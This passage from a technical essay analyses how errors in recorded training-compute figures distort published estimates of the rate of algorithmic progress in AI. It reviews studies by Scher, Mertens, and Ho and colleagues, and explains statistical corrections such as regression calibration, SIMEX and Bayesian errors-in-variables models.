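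With this slope, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 2.7× a year. It falls by 3.5× if the trend in *b* comes from the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of the most capable ones. Random errors in compute flatten this slope less than they flatten the slope from a joint regression, because this slope is estimated from the whole spread of compute, including the growth over time. Both estimates are probably too low.

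The joint regression gives progress of about 20× a year. Its date coefficient is 0.37, which implies a compute slope of about 0.12, or 0.73 of the average Llama slope. Random error in the compute figures with a reliability ratio λ of 0.73 would shrink the slope by this much. If compute grew about 4× a year, that error would also make true progress of 6× a year look like just under 20×, as in the earlier illustration with Likely-level errors.

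The attenuation formula also predicts a date coefficient of 0.36, close to the fitted 0.37, but this match isn't extra evidence. Both fits have to account for roughly the same yearly rise in capability, so a lower compute slope means a higher date coefficient whatever the cause.

The joint regression's slope could also be lower for other reasons. The two-step slope comes from 12 Llama models, while the joint regression uses a much more varied sample. The correlation between compute and date also makes the joint regression's slope imprecise, so it could be low by chance. The selection bias that Whitfill described could flatten it too.

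Llama 3.1 is a further reason for doubt, because its slope is also 0.12 and its estimate also 20× a year, even though the random error in its compute should be tiny. The joint regression could be right and the average Llama slope too high.

### The cheapest model at each date

Ho, Denain and colleagues also made fixed-capability comparisons. They divided the index into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started with the first model that had a compute figure and added each later model that used less compute than any before it. They fitted a line if this gave at least three models. Ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

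The ten estimates are not independent. The two fastest rates, 400× and 300×, come from the bands 1.2–1.5 and 1.3–1.6, which share most of their range. The width of a band can also create apparent progress. At a slope of 0.168, a model at the bottom of a band needs only a sixth of the compute of a model at the top, even with the same algorithms. Short intervals between models add to the problem. GPT-5 came a month after Grok 4, and its fivefold compute saving annualizes to 5¹².

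The same data can show how much capability rises each year at a fixed amount of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues grouped models whose compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference level and found rises of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At a slope of 0.168, the median corresponds to algorithmic progress of about 11× a year. But a typical error in a Confident-level compute figure is a factor of 2, which is larger than the factor of √2 that defines the groups, so many models could be in the wrong group.

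Choosing the cheapest model also favours entries whose recorded compute is too low, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. The next table shows how quickly. It assumes that all the models in a list reach the same score with the same true compute, and that their recorded figures have independent lognormal errors:

| Models to choose from | Lowest figure is too low by, Confident | Lowest figure is too low by, Likely |
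|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 5 | 2.2× | 5.1× |
| 10 | 2.8× | 8.7× |
| 20 | 3.5× | 14× |

With Confident-level error, going from 2 models to 10 lowers the expected minimum compute estimate by 0.28 orders of magnitude, which looks like a 1.9× gain even if algorithms haven't improved. If the extra models appear within six months, this spurious gain is equivalent to 3.7× per year. With Likely-level error, the spurious gain is 3.9×, equivalent to 15× per year over the same six months.

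These studies usually compare each model with all earlier ones, so the number of candidates only grows, and this affects the slope. If every date had the same number of candidates, the minimum would be too low by the same factor throughout. The starting point is a single model, the first to reach the score, which was not selected for its low compute figure.

Well-calibrated best guesses would reduce this bias but probably not remove it. A model that reaches a high score with little recorded compute is more likely than others to have used more compute than recorded.

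The two-step fit has a similar problem when it follows the models with the highest *b* instead of the most capable ones. If a model's recorded compute is too low, its *b* is too high, so models with this error are more likely to be on the frontier. Using this frontier raises the central estimate from 6× to 9× a year, but models can also reach it through better algorithms, which could explain the difference.

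### The catch-up estimate and its corrections

The estimate of 60× a year comes from this kind of comparison. In the LessWrong forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. It may be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train on the output of existing models and already know the capability is achievable.

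For each index score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median rate across the scores is 16× a year. The headline figure of 57× a year is a mean using weights that Scher chose by judgement.

Much of the gap between the mean and the median comes from the line fitted for a score of 45, which gives a rate of about 30,000× a year. Without that score, the weighted mean would be about 25×. The line starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and reached the same level with a much lower compute estimate. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve by an order of magnitude in that week, but the line is still very steep without Grok 3, at 3.5 orders of magnitude a year.

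An early version of the analysis used Epoch AI's figures unchanged and gave much higher rates, such as 200× a year. Scher traced this to incorrect compute entries for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, then checked other influential models and changed some of their figures. If the 200× was also a weighted mean, correcting a few of the table's roughly 80 models cut the yearly rate by a factor of 3.5, which lowered the slope from 2.3 to 1.76 orders of magnitude a year and raised the halving time from 1.6 to 2.1 months.

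Checking the most influential models is sensible, but it mainly finds compute figures that are too low. A model trained with little compute rarely appears on the line if its recorded figure is too high, so nobody has a reason to check it. Once an analyst corrects the lowest figure, the next-lowest takes its place, and it may also be too low, though by less.

Scher also repeated the analysis with different confidence labels:

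| Compute figures included | Models scoring at least 5 | Median rate | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89 | 70× a year | 55× a year |
| Confident and Likely | 80 | 16× | 57× |
| Confident only | 61 | 13× | 47× |

The median falls as the less certain compute figures are excluded, and most of the fall comes from the four highest scores, where including Grok 4 gives rates of up to 10¹⁶ a year. Minimum-selection bias would also make the median fall, but the weighted mean, which gives those four scores no weight, hardly changes.

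Using only Confident compute figures lowers the rate for a score of 10 from 70× to 1.2× a year and raises the rate for a score of 20 from 9× to 40×. One reason is that the Confident analysis leaves out GPT-4, whose compute is an outside estimate. In the main analysis, GPT-4 is the first model on the trend lines for the four lowest scores.

Scher tested for outliers by removing one model at a time from each line, recalculating which models used the least compute and refitting. For a score of 30, the slope stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, but for a score of 10 it ranged from 0.06 to 7. Scher concluded that outliers weren't the main reason for the fast rates. That seems right for single models, but the test can't rule out minimum-selection bias, because each removed model is replaced by the remaining one with the lowest compute figure.

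A comparison of two well-documented models supports fast progress more directly. Scher calculated 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B and 7.8 × 10²³ for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was released about 7.5 months later and scored higher on the benchmarks. An 11-fold reduction in training compute over that time is equivalent to about 46-fold a year, and errors in the compute estimates are unlikely to explain much of it. However, Scher picked two models near the efficiency frontier. The newer one also used about seven times as many output tokens on the index, so some of its advantage comes from extra compute when answering.

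Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the study by Ho, Denain and colleagues, was the main critic in the replies. He argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the results, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell to 44×. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong, but pointed out that this was still a large change from removing only two models.

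Shah objected more broadly that a method isn't reliable if its results range from 1.15× to more than 10¹⁶× a year. Shah also expected the method to overestimate catch-up progress, because developers increasingly optimize for benchmarks and because reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used when answering. Scher replied that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× a year Scher had previously believed. Shah also thought 3× was too low.

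DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction. Testing either forecast depends heavily on the compute figure for one model, the one that reaches 65 with the least compute.

Missing compute figures also affect the estimates. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, but there was no good estimate of its compute. With o1 included, that line would have started lower and been less steep.

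### Progress inferred from time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the log of the time horizon as the measure of performance in the formula *a* = *s*/*k* − *g*. It takes the compute slope *k* from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the yearly rise *s* from METR's data, and the growth of compute *g* from Epoch AI's figures for the non-Chinese models in that data. The resulting estimate is 1.27 log units a year (95% interval 0.67 to 3.61), or 3.5× a year (1.9× to 37×), which gives a halving time of 6.6 months.

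Random errors in compute hardly affect *g*, but errors in *k* are more serious. The paper gives *k* as about 0.454. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the estimate of 1.27 (3.5× a year) implies that compute grew about 3.9× a year. Lowering *k* by 10% would then raise the estimate to 4.7× a year, and raising it by 10% would lower the estimate to 2.8×. Because *k* is in the denominator, the interval extends much further upward than downward.

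The slope depends on how compute is defined. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the smaller models were much further from the best balance of parameters and data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. To illustrate, if models with 8 and 405 billion parameters are both trained on 15 trillion tokens, the larger one uses 51 times as much actual compute but 88 times as much adjusted compute, which lowers the slope between them by about 12%. In the real data, the adjustment raised the share of variance explained within the families from 0.906 to 0.949.

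The choice of model families is also questionable. Whitfill and colleagues say that these families involve minimal distillation, but Ho, Denain and colleagues could add Qwen 2.5 only when they included distilled models. If the smaller Qwen models did learn from larger ones, they would perform too well for their recorded compute, which would make the slope too low and the rate too high. Most of the time horizons in the slope estimate are imputed from benchmark scores. Those of the Llama models were measured directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than is usual for METR.

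Recent changes in the time-horizon trend affect the estimate even more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites newer METR doubling times of 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. With the same slope and compute growth, these doubling times would imply algorithmic progress of 4.4× and 18× a year. The 18× figure is too high if recorded compute leaves out a growing amount of compute used for reinforcement learning.

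### Re-estimates from 2026

The 7.5-fold efficiency gain that Mertens and colleagues found is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of their first and last periods. They also fitted their regression to smaller samples. The gains below follow from their published coefficients:

| Sample | Models | Compute slope | Gain over the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 7.5× |
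| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 51× |

The half with more compute has the lowest slope and by far the highest estimate. Attenuation could partly explain the low slope, because this half covers a narrower range of compute and includes large proprietary models whose parameter and token counts were estimated by outsiders. But returns to compute may also be lower for large models on this benchmark. The period effects behind the 2.2× and 1.7× estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

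To test whether the outside estimates mattered, Mertens and colleagues dropped 16 models that relied on them. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with a listed compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure appears to be based on total instead of active parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for total parameters, which matches the listed figure, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for active parameters.

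The mistake affects their explanation of progress at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, the benchmark score rose by about 1.8 in log-odds, and they attributed 1.5 of that to compute. With the active parameter count and the same slope, compute would account for only about 0.5. Correcting one row wouldn't change a regression on 793 models much, but it greatly weakens this check on their finding that compute explains most frontier progress.

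The best model in the full sample is GPT-4.5, with training compute of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10^27.6). A commenter on Scher's post put the figure at about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth of that. The lower figure would reduce the 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute that Mertens and colleagues report to about 250-fold.

Their fixed-score results show how much the minimum compute for a given score depends on the number of models compared. For a score of 15%, the minimum fell 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Some of the difference may be real, because models vary in efficiency. Even within a developer, after adjusting for date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, though that spread also includes errors in the compute figures.

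The 50-fold reduction in compute also depends on what the final figure includes. The model with the lowest compute is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, listed at 10^21.4 FLOP, which is enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made it by shrinking and distilling a larger model, and the listed figure excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

One slope may not fit the whole period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that earlier experiments showed conclusively that algorithmic gains have favoured large training runs, and that a model with a constant proportional gain is therefore wrong. Mertens and colleagues tested whether their slope changed. It was 0.64 in the first period and 0.13 and 0.16 higher in the next two, but neither increase was statistically significant. If compute figures became less accurate over time, attenuation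 could have hidden a real increase.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, while the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. This is hard to reconcile with very fast progress on every kind of task. Each limit is based on a high quantile of scores instead of the single best model, so it doesn't keep rising just because the sample grows. However, models with underestimated compute can still push it up.

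In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho is sceptical of lines fitted to a handful of models trained with little compute, and also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies progress of 2× to 5× a year.

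*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates and gets a lower rate of 2.5× a year (0.92 log units), with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Ho's best guess of 10× is outside that range. The paper's primary estimate uses the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it doesn't depend on training compute figures. But it measures the compute needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train one.

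The difference affects the answer to the paper's question of whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute. In its simulations, this never happens in the fifth of cases where efficiency improves most slowly, but happens in 85% of the cases where it improves fastest.

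## Correcting the fits and checking them against runs with known compute

If researchers know roughly how large the errors in a table of compute figures are, they can use standard statistical methods to correct a joint regression for them. These methods differ mainly in what researchers have to know in advance. The alternative is to retrain old and new models and count the operations. This avoids reconstructed compute figures but limits the comparison to methods and model sizes that a research team can afford to test.

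The table below uses invented data for 800 models, 200 in each row, to show how the corrections work. Scores rise by 10 points per order of magnitude of compute and by 5 points a year at fixed compute, and compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The correct rate of algorithmic progress is therefore 0.5 orders of magnitude (3.2×) a year, a halving time of 7.2 months. In each row, half of the recorded compute figures are too low by 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 3), and the other half too high by the same factor.

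| Release | True compute, log₁₀ FLOP | Recorded compute, log₁₀ FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22.0 | 21.5 or 22.5 | 30 |
| 2022 | 24.0 | 23.5 or 24.5 | 50 |
| 2024 | 23.4 | 22.9 or 23.9 | 54 |
| 2024 | 25.4 | 24.9 or 25.9 | 74 |

A joint regression on the recorded figures gives a slope of 8 instead of 10 and a time trend of 6.4 points a year instead of 5. The estimated rate is therefore 0.8 orders of magnitude (6.3×) a year, which is a halving time of 4.5 months.

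### Dividing by the reliability ratio

Among models of the same date in this table, recorded log compute has a variance of 1.25, of which the errors contribute 0.25. The reliability ratio λ is therefore 0.8, and dividing the fitted slope by 0.8 gives the correct 10. Rearranging the attenuation formula corrects the rate directly:

$$a = \lambda(\hat{a} + g) - g = 0.8 \times (0.8 + 0.7) - 0.7 = 0.5$$

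The hard part is knowing the size of the errors. If the analyst of this table took it from one of Epoch AI's confidence labels instead, the correction would give quite different answers:

| Assumed standard deviation of the errors | Implied λ | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (Confident) | 0.93 | 5.0× a year |
| 0.50 (the true value) | 0.80 | 3.2× a year |
| 0.61 (Likely) | 0.70 | 2.3× a year |
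| 0.91 (Speculative) | 0.34 | Compute needed *rises* about 1.5× a year |

The correction can also fail. Assuming Likely-level errors for the large-scale models in the trends by Sevilla and colleagues would make λ negative, which is impossible.

The formula also assumes classical errors. If the recorded figures were well-calibrated best guesses, with Berkson errors, an uncorrected estimate of 0.8 would be right on average and the correction would make it worse.

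### Regression calibration

A single λ is crude when some figures come from a developer's own report and others are little more than guesses. Regression calibration corrects each figure separately. It replaces the recorded value with the expected true value, given the record and the date, and then fits the usual regression:

corrected log compute = typical value for the date + λ × (recorded value − typical value)

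In the invented table, the typical value for 2024 is 24.4. A recorded value of 25.9 becomes 24.4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 25.6, which halves the compute figure. When every row is adjusted the same way, the regression gives a slope of 10.

With real data, λ can differ by confidence label. If true compute varies by one order of magnitude among models of the same date, the correction reduces a recorded value of ten times the typical compute to 8.3 times if the record is labelled Confident, 5.4 times if it is Likely and 3.5 times if it is Speculative. The least certain entries therefore stay in the sample but have less influence on the slope.

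The best source for these adjustments would be a set of models with both an old compute estimate and a later disclosure by the developer. Regressing the disclosed values on the old estimates and the date shows how far to adjust the remaining entries. This also works if some of the error is Berkson, because the regression then makes smaller adjustments. But the disclosed models have to resemble the others, so a correction learned from openly released models may be wrong for closed ones.

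Regression calibration is exact for a straight-line fit but only approximate for a curved scaling law. The usual standard errors are too small because they don't include the uncertainty in λ. A bootstrap that repeats the calibration for every sample can fix this.

### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, measures how the estimate responds to extra error and then works backwards:

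1. Fit the regression to the recorded figures.
2. Add a random error to every log compute figure, with the same variance as the errors already there. Refit, repeat this many times and average the results.
3. Repeat step 2 with twice that added variance.
4. Plot the estimates against the total error variance and extend the trend back to zero.

For the invented table, the average results are approximately:

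| Added error variance | Total error variance | Slope | Rate, orders of magnitude a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 months |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 months |
| None | 0.25 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 4.5 months |
| Extrapolated | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 7.2 months |

Each addition raises the rate by 0.3, so going back one step from 0.8 gives the correct 0.5. The slope doesn't follow a straight line. Extending a line through the two highest fitted slopes gives only 9.3, and a quadratic through all three gives 9.7. It is therefore better to extrapolate only the rate, at least in this simple model.

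SIMEX has the advantage of working with almost any fit, including curved scaling laws with separate terms for parameters and data, and each entry can have its own error size. The analyst still has to know the error variance, and the method corrects only for classical error. With a more complicated fit, nobody knows the exact shape of the extrapolation curve, and the answer depends on extending that curve beyond the observed points.

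### The jittering mistake

Jittering the figures as in step 2, without extrapolating back, only attenuates the slope further.

In the invented table, adding jitter moves the central estimate from 6.3× to about 13× a year, when the true rate is 3.2×. If the researcher also resamples the models with a bootstrap, the 95% interval for the rate is roughly 0.75–0.85 orders of magnitude a year without jitter and 1.0–1.2 with it. The interval with jitter is wider, but it is further from the correct value of 0.5.

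Jittering also attenuates the slope if the original errors are Berkson, even though the first regression was unbiased in that case. Filling in plausible values for true compute can work if the values are based on the AI model's score as well as its recorded compute. A Bayesian model can generate such values.

### A second estimate of the same run

All the methods described so far require outside information about the size of the errors. A second estimate of each model's compute can replace that information if its errors are independent of those in the first. For example, one estimate could come from counting operations and the other from chip-hours.

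Statisticians call a variable used in this way an instrument. Among models of the same date, the slope is

$$k = \frac{\text{covariance of the second estimate with performance}}{\text{covariance of the second estimate with the first}}$$

Errors that affect only one of the estimates drop out of both covariances. In the invented table, a second set of figures that were each wrong by a factor of ten would still give a slope of 10 on average, though a less precise one.

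Errors that affect both estimates, such as those from an unreported training phase, don't drop out. If half of the error variance in the invented table were common to both estimates, the slope would be 8.9.

Suppose an analyst using the hardware method assumes 30% utilization for every model. Developers with better engineers probably run their chips closer to peak speed, so the method underestimates their compute. If those developers also have better algorithms, this error is correlated with performance and makes the slope too low.

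There are also few models to use. Epoch AI's database gives a training time for only 15% of its entries, about 560 models, and some of those lack the other necessary details. Morand and colleagues had 106 pairs of estimates, but not all were independent. The models documented well enough for two estimates are also the ones whose estimates need the least correction.

### Errors in performance as well as compute

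Deming regression fits a line while allowing for errors in both variables. It requires the ratio of the error variance in performance to that in compute, but not either variance itself. A very large ratio gives the ordinary regression of performance on compute, and a ratio near zero gives the reverse regression, so the estimate falls between the bounds set by those two regressions.

Deming regression needs the variance of the errors in performance, which include all variation that doesn't come from date or compute. Suppose that scores vary by 5 points among models with the same date and true compute. An imprecise benchmark causes 2 points of this, and real differences in algorithms cause the rest. The error variance should be calculated from the full 5-point variation.

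In the earlier illustration, Likely-level errors raised the estimated rate from the true 3× a year to 7.6×. Deming regression gives the correct 3× when it uses the full 5 points, but overcorrects to 2.0× when it uses only the 2 points of benchmark noise. Repeating the benchmark would reveal only those 2 points.

### Treating true compute as unknown

A Bayesian model can combine most of these ideas. It treats the true log compute of every model as an unknown quantity and estimates it along with the slope and the time trend. A basic version has three parts:

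- True log compute varies around a trend over time, with standard deviation *s*.
- Recorded log compute equals true log compute plus an error, with a standard deviation set by the confidence label.
- Performance depends on *true* log compute and date, plus noise.

The first part corrects the attenuated slope. Without it, every value of true compute is equally plausible before the record is considered. The estimate of true compute then centres on the recorded figure before performance is considered, just as with a best guess, and the slope is as attenuated as before. An analyst who leaves it out could therefore add an error term for compute and get wider intervals but no correction.

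The estimated compute of each model also depends on its performance. If a score is surprisingly low for the recorded compute, the fit lowers the compute estimate, because the record was probably too high. This is legitimate within the regression, but the revised figures should not go back into a database, because they would be circular in the same way as compute inferred from benchmark scores.

The main practical advantage is flexibility. The analyst can allow for a few enormous mistakes by using an error distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and can add a term for error that drifts over time, such as the growing amount of uncounted reinforcement learning. The analyst can also treat some entries as best guesses and others as noisy measurements.

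These corrections don't add information about the errors. If all the distributions are normal and the analyst lets the fit estimate the error size freely, a range of sizes fits the data equally well, so the answer depends on the prior assumptions. Realistic error sizes from later disclosures would improve the estimate more than a more complicated model would.

### What published studies correct for

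The best-known fits leave the compute slope uncorrected. Erdil and Besiroglu's fit for image classifiers and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit for language models both use bootstraps to compute their intervals. Bootstraps measure how much the estimates vary between samples of models, but they don't remove the attenuation.

Other studies have refitted without the least certain compute figures. Scher used the confidence labels to exclude them, and Mertens and colleagues dropped 16 models. This reduces the errors, but it also changes which models are in the sample, so it can't show how much of the shift in the estimate comes from measurement error.

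Epoch AI revised its capabilities index in November 2026 to use a Bayesian model. According to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The uncertainty appears to concern scores, not compute. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index is calculated from benchmark results, and the estimated quantities include each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty.

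Better intervals for capability would still help with a correction, because they show how much of the variation in scores comes from imprecise measurement. But regressing the new index on compute gives the same attenuated slope as before unless the researcher also models the errors in compute.

### Pooling estimates with shared errors

Averaging several published estimates is another way to deal with their uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* averages four rates of algorithmic progress, in natural-log units a year:

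| Source of the estimate | Rate | Weight | Uses reconstructed inputs of past models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price of running open models | 1.17 | 1/2 | No |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Retraining experiments, excluding gains that grow with scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | No |

The weighted average is 0.92, or 2.5× a year. Errors in the four estimates would partly cancel if they were independent, but the language and vision estimates both come from Epoch AI researchers who reconstructed details of past models from papers. Errors in those details can attenuate the regressions used for both estimates. Each estimate then equals the true rate plus a shared error and an error of its own. Averaging *n* such estimates with equal weights divides the variance of their own errors by *n* but leaves the shared error unchanged.

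Suppose λ is 0.9 for both fits, compute doubled every six months in both samples, and the inputs of the language fit are treated as a single compute variable. The corrected rates would then be 0.75 for language and 0.69 for vision, and the pooled rate would fall from 0.92 to 0.84.

That small change matters for whether AI research could accelerate itself. In the paper's model, this requires the rate of efficiency progress to exceed the growth rate of research staff, which the paper puts at 0.86, and a similar condition on capabilities to hold. The correction would lower the pooled rate of efficiency progress from 1.07 times the staff growth rate to 0.98 times, just below the threshold.

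Other choices matter at least as much. The pool uses the preprint's halving time of 8.4 months for language models. Using the 6.1 months that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got after correcting their table would raise the pooled rate to 0.98, which is higher than the original average. Correcting errors in a real table can move an estimate in either direction.

The paper also averages the standard deviations of the four estimates on a logarithmic scale. This is cautious because it gives about the same result as assuming that all the errors move together, so the pooled interval doesn't become narrower just because there are four sources. However, a wide interval doesn't correct an error in the central estimate. The best protection against compute errors here is that two-thirds of the weight is on estimates that don't depend on reconstructed training figures.

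### Training image classifiers again

Hernandez and Brown avoided most of the problem by training models themselves. They calculated the compute each model needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by multiplying the FLOP per training image, the number of images per pass through the data, and the number of passes. They used a software library to count the FLOP per image and checked its counts against other methods for several models.

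This also allowed them to separate two sources of progress, fewer FLOP per pass and fewer passes. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, needed about 2.6 times as many FLOP per pass as AlexNet but only an eleventh as many passes, for a 4.3-fold overall saving. EfficientNet-b0, the last model in the trend, needed half AlexNet's FLOP per pass and one twenty-second as many passes, which gives the 44-fold saving and 16-month halving time. EfficientNet-b0's developers supplied its training details.

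Even with exact operation counts, the choice of learning-rate schedule left a large uncertainty. Hernandez and Brown originally used the standard schedule, in which the learning rate drops suddenly after 30 passes through the training data. Many models reached AlexNet's accuracy at 31 passes, just after the drop. Making the decline smoother often increased the measured compute saving by a factor of 2 to 4 but had no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

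For example, ShuffleNet v2 had a 25-fold saving by 2018. If the smoother schedule accounted for a factor of 2 to 4 of that, the saving with the original schedule would have been 6- to 12-fold, and the halving time over six years would be 20 to 27 months instead of about 16. This error would be as large as many of the errors in reconstructed compute figures, even though the compute of every run was known.

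Two other choices probably made progress look slower. The retrained AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, and the target was AlexNet's level of accuracy, at which only AlexNet had been designed to do well. With the target raised to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger model, the study found a tenfold saving in training compute over four years. That is a halving time of 17 months, similar to the result for AlexNet's accuracy.

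### Training language models again

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies this approach to language models and measures how the saving changes with the size of the training run.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, started with a small transformer and changed one component at a time. They tested activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers), ways of representing word order, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers (the rules for updating parameters). For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of 2.

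The savings also overlapped. Compared with an LSTM, all the tested changes together reduced compute 7.9-fold, while multiplying their individual savings would give a 21.7-fold reduction. A total built from separate published improvements can therefore be much too high, even if every measurement is correct.

The next experiments trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. A modern transformer and one without four of the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same scaling exponent, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale tested. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

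The researchers also calculated what developers gained by switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's. They combined these results and extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7× |
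| Changes whose saving doesn't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

Over eleven years, this averages 2.1× a year, a halving time of about 11 months. The 2.6× includes a published estimate for mixture-of-experts models, which the team didn't train, and an adjustment for overlapping savings. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites a total of 6,930× for the same work, while the current text gives 3,360×. This difference doesn't affect the last row of the pool, because the part independent of scale is about 2.6× in both cases. Using the current total instead of that part would raise the pooled rate from 0.92 to 1.03.

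The experiments still use one number from Epoch AI's database, the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute that links each date to a typical training run. The result isn't very sensitive to this number. In the study, the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% when compute grows 4.1-fold. Doubling the assumed compute for 2023 would therefore raise the total by about 27% and the yearly rate from 2.09× to 2.14×.

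Extrapolation is a larger source of uncertainty. Training a model with 29 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 figure. Over that distance, an error of 0.1 in the exponent for how the saving grows would change the result 3.2-fold. The researchers also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and more tuning might improve the old designs and reduce the measured gain.

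The choice of baseline also affects the rate. Relative to an LSTM, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers grows by 63% a year as training runs get larger, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. More accurate compute figures can't remove this difference, because the two rates measure progress against different baselines.

A follow-up used the NanoGPT speedrun records. The speedrun fixes the target loss and the training data, and limits the main contest to about 124 million active parameters. Extending the comparison back to GPT-2 in 2019 shows required FLOP falling by a factor of about 1.6 a year, a halving time of nearly 18 months. The earlier experiments imply almost the same rate at a fixed scale of around 10¹⁸ FLOP.

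This agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, which both sources cover, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold total saving and the speedrun records imply a 6.8-fold one. Competitors may have found tricks that work only for this contest, and the experiments may have missed some improvements. The FLOP estimates from AI coding tools also add uncertainty.

### Why the experiments give slower progress

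The experimental rate of 2.1× a year is lower than the 2.8× that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper describes the gap as a factor of 6.5, from 22,000-fold to 3,360-fold. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated the 22,000-fold saving for the nine years from 2014 to 2023, while the experimental total covers eleven years. At 2.8× a year, the saving over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be about 28-fold.

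Random error in the historical figures could produce a gap of this size. In an illustration that treats the inputs of the language fit as a single compute variable growing 4.1× a year, a λ of 0.88 would turn a true rate of 2.1× into 2.8×. If true compute varied by one order of magnitude among models of the same date, that λ would require typical errors of only a factor of 2.4, slightly above the Confident level. Errors of that size are plausible, but the experiments also leave out real sources of progress, which could explain the gap instead.

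Data quality is probably the most important omission. The MIT team didn't compare datasets, partly because loss on one dataset isn't directly comparable with loss on another. They cite a large study in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, while the newest dataset had a claimed tenfold gain. The speedrun also keeps the data fixed. Its follow-up estimates that including better data, and better use of it, would raise the estimated rate of progress from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year. That adjustment depends on how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. OpenAI didn't publish that number, and the estimate of it could be wrong by a factor of three.

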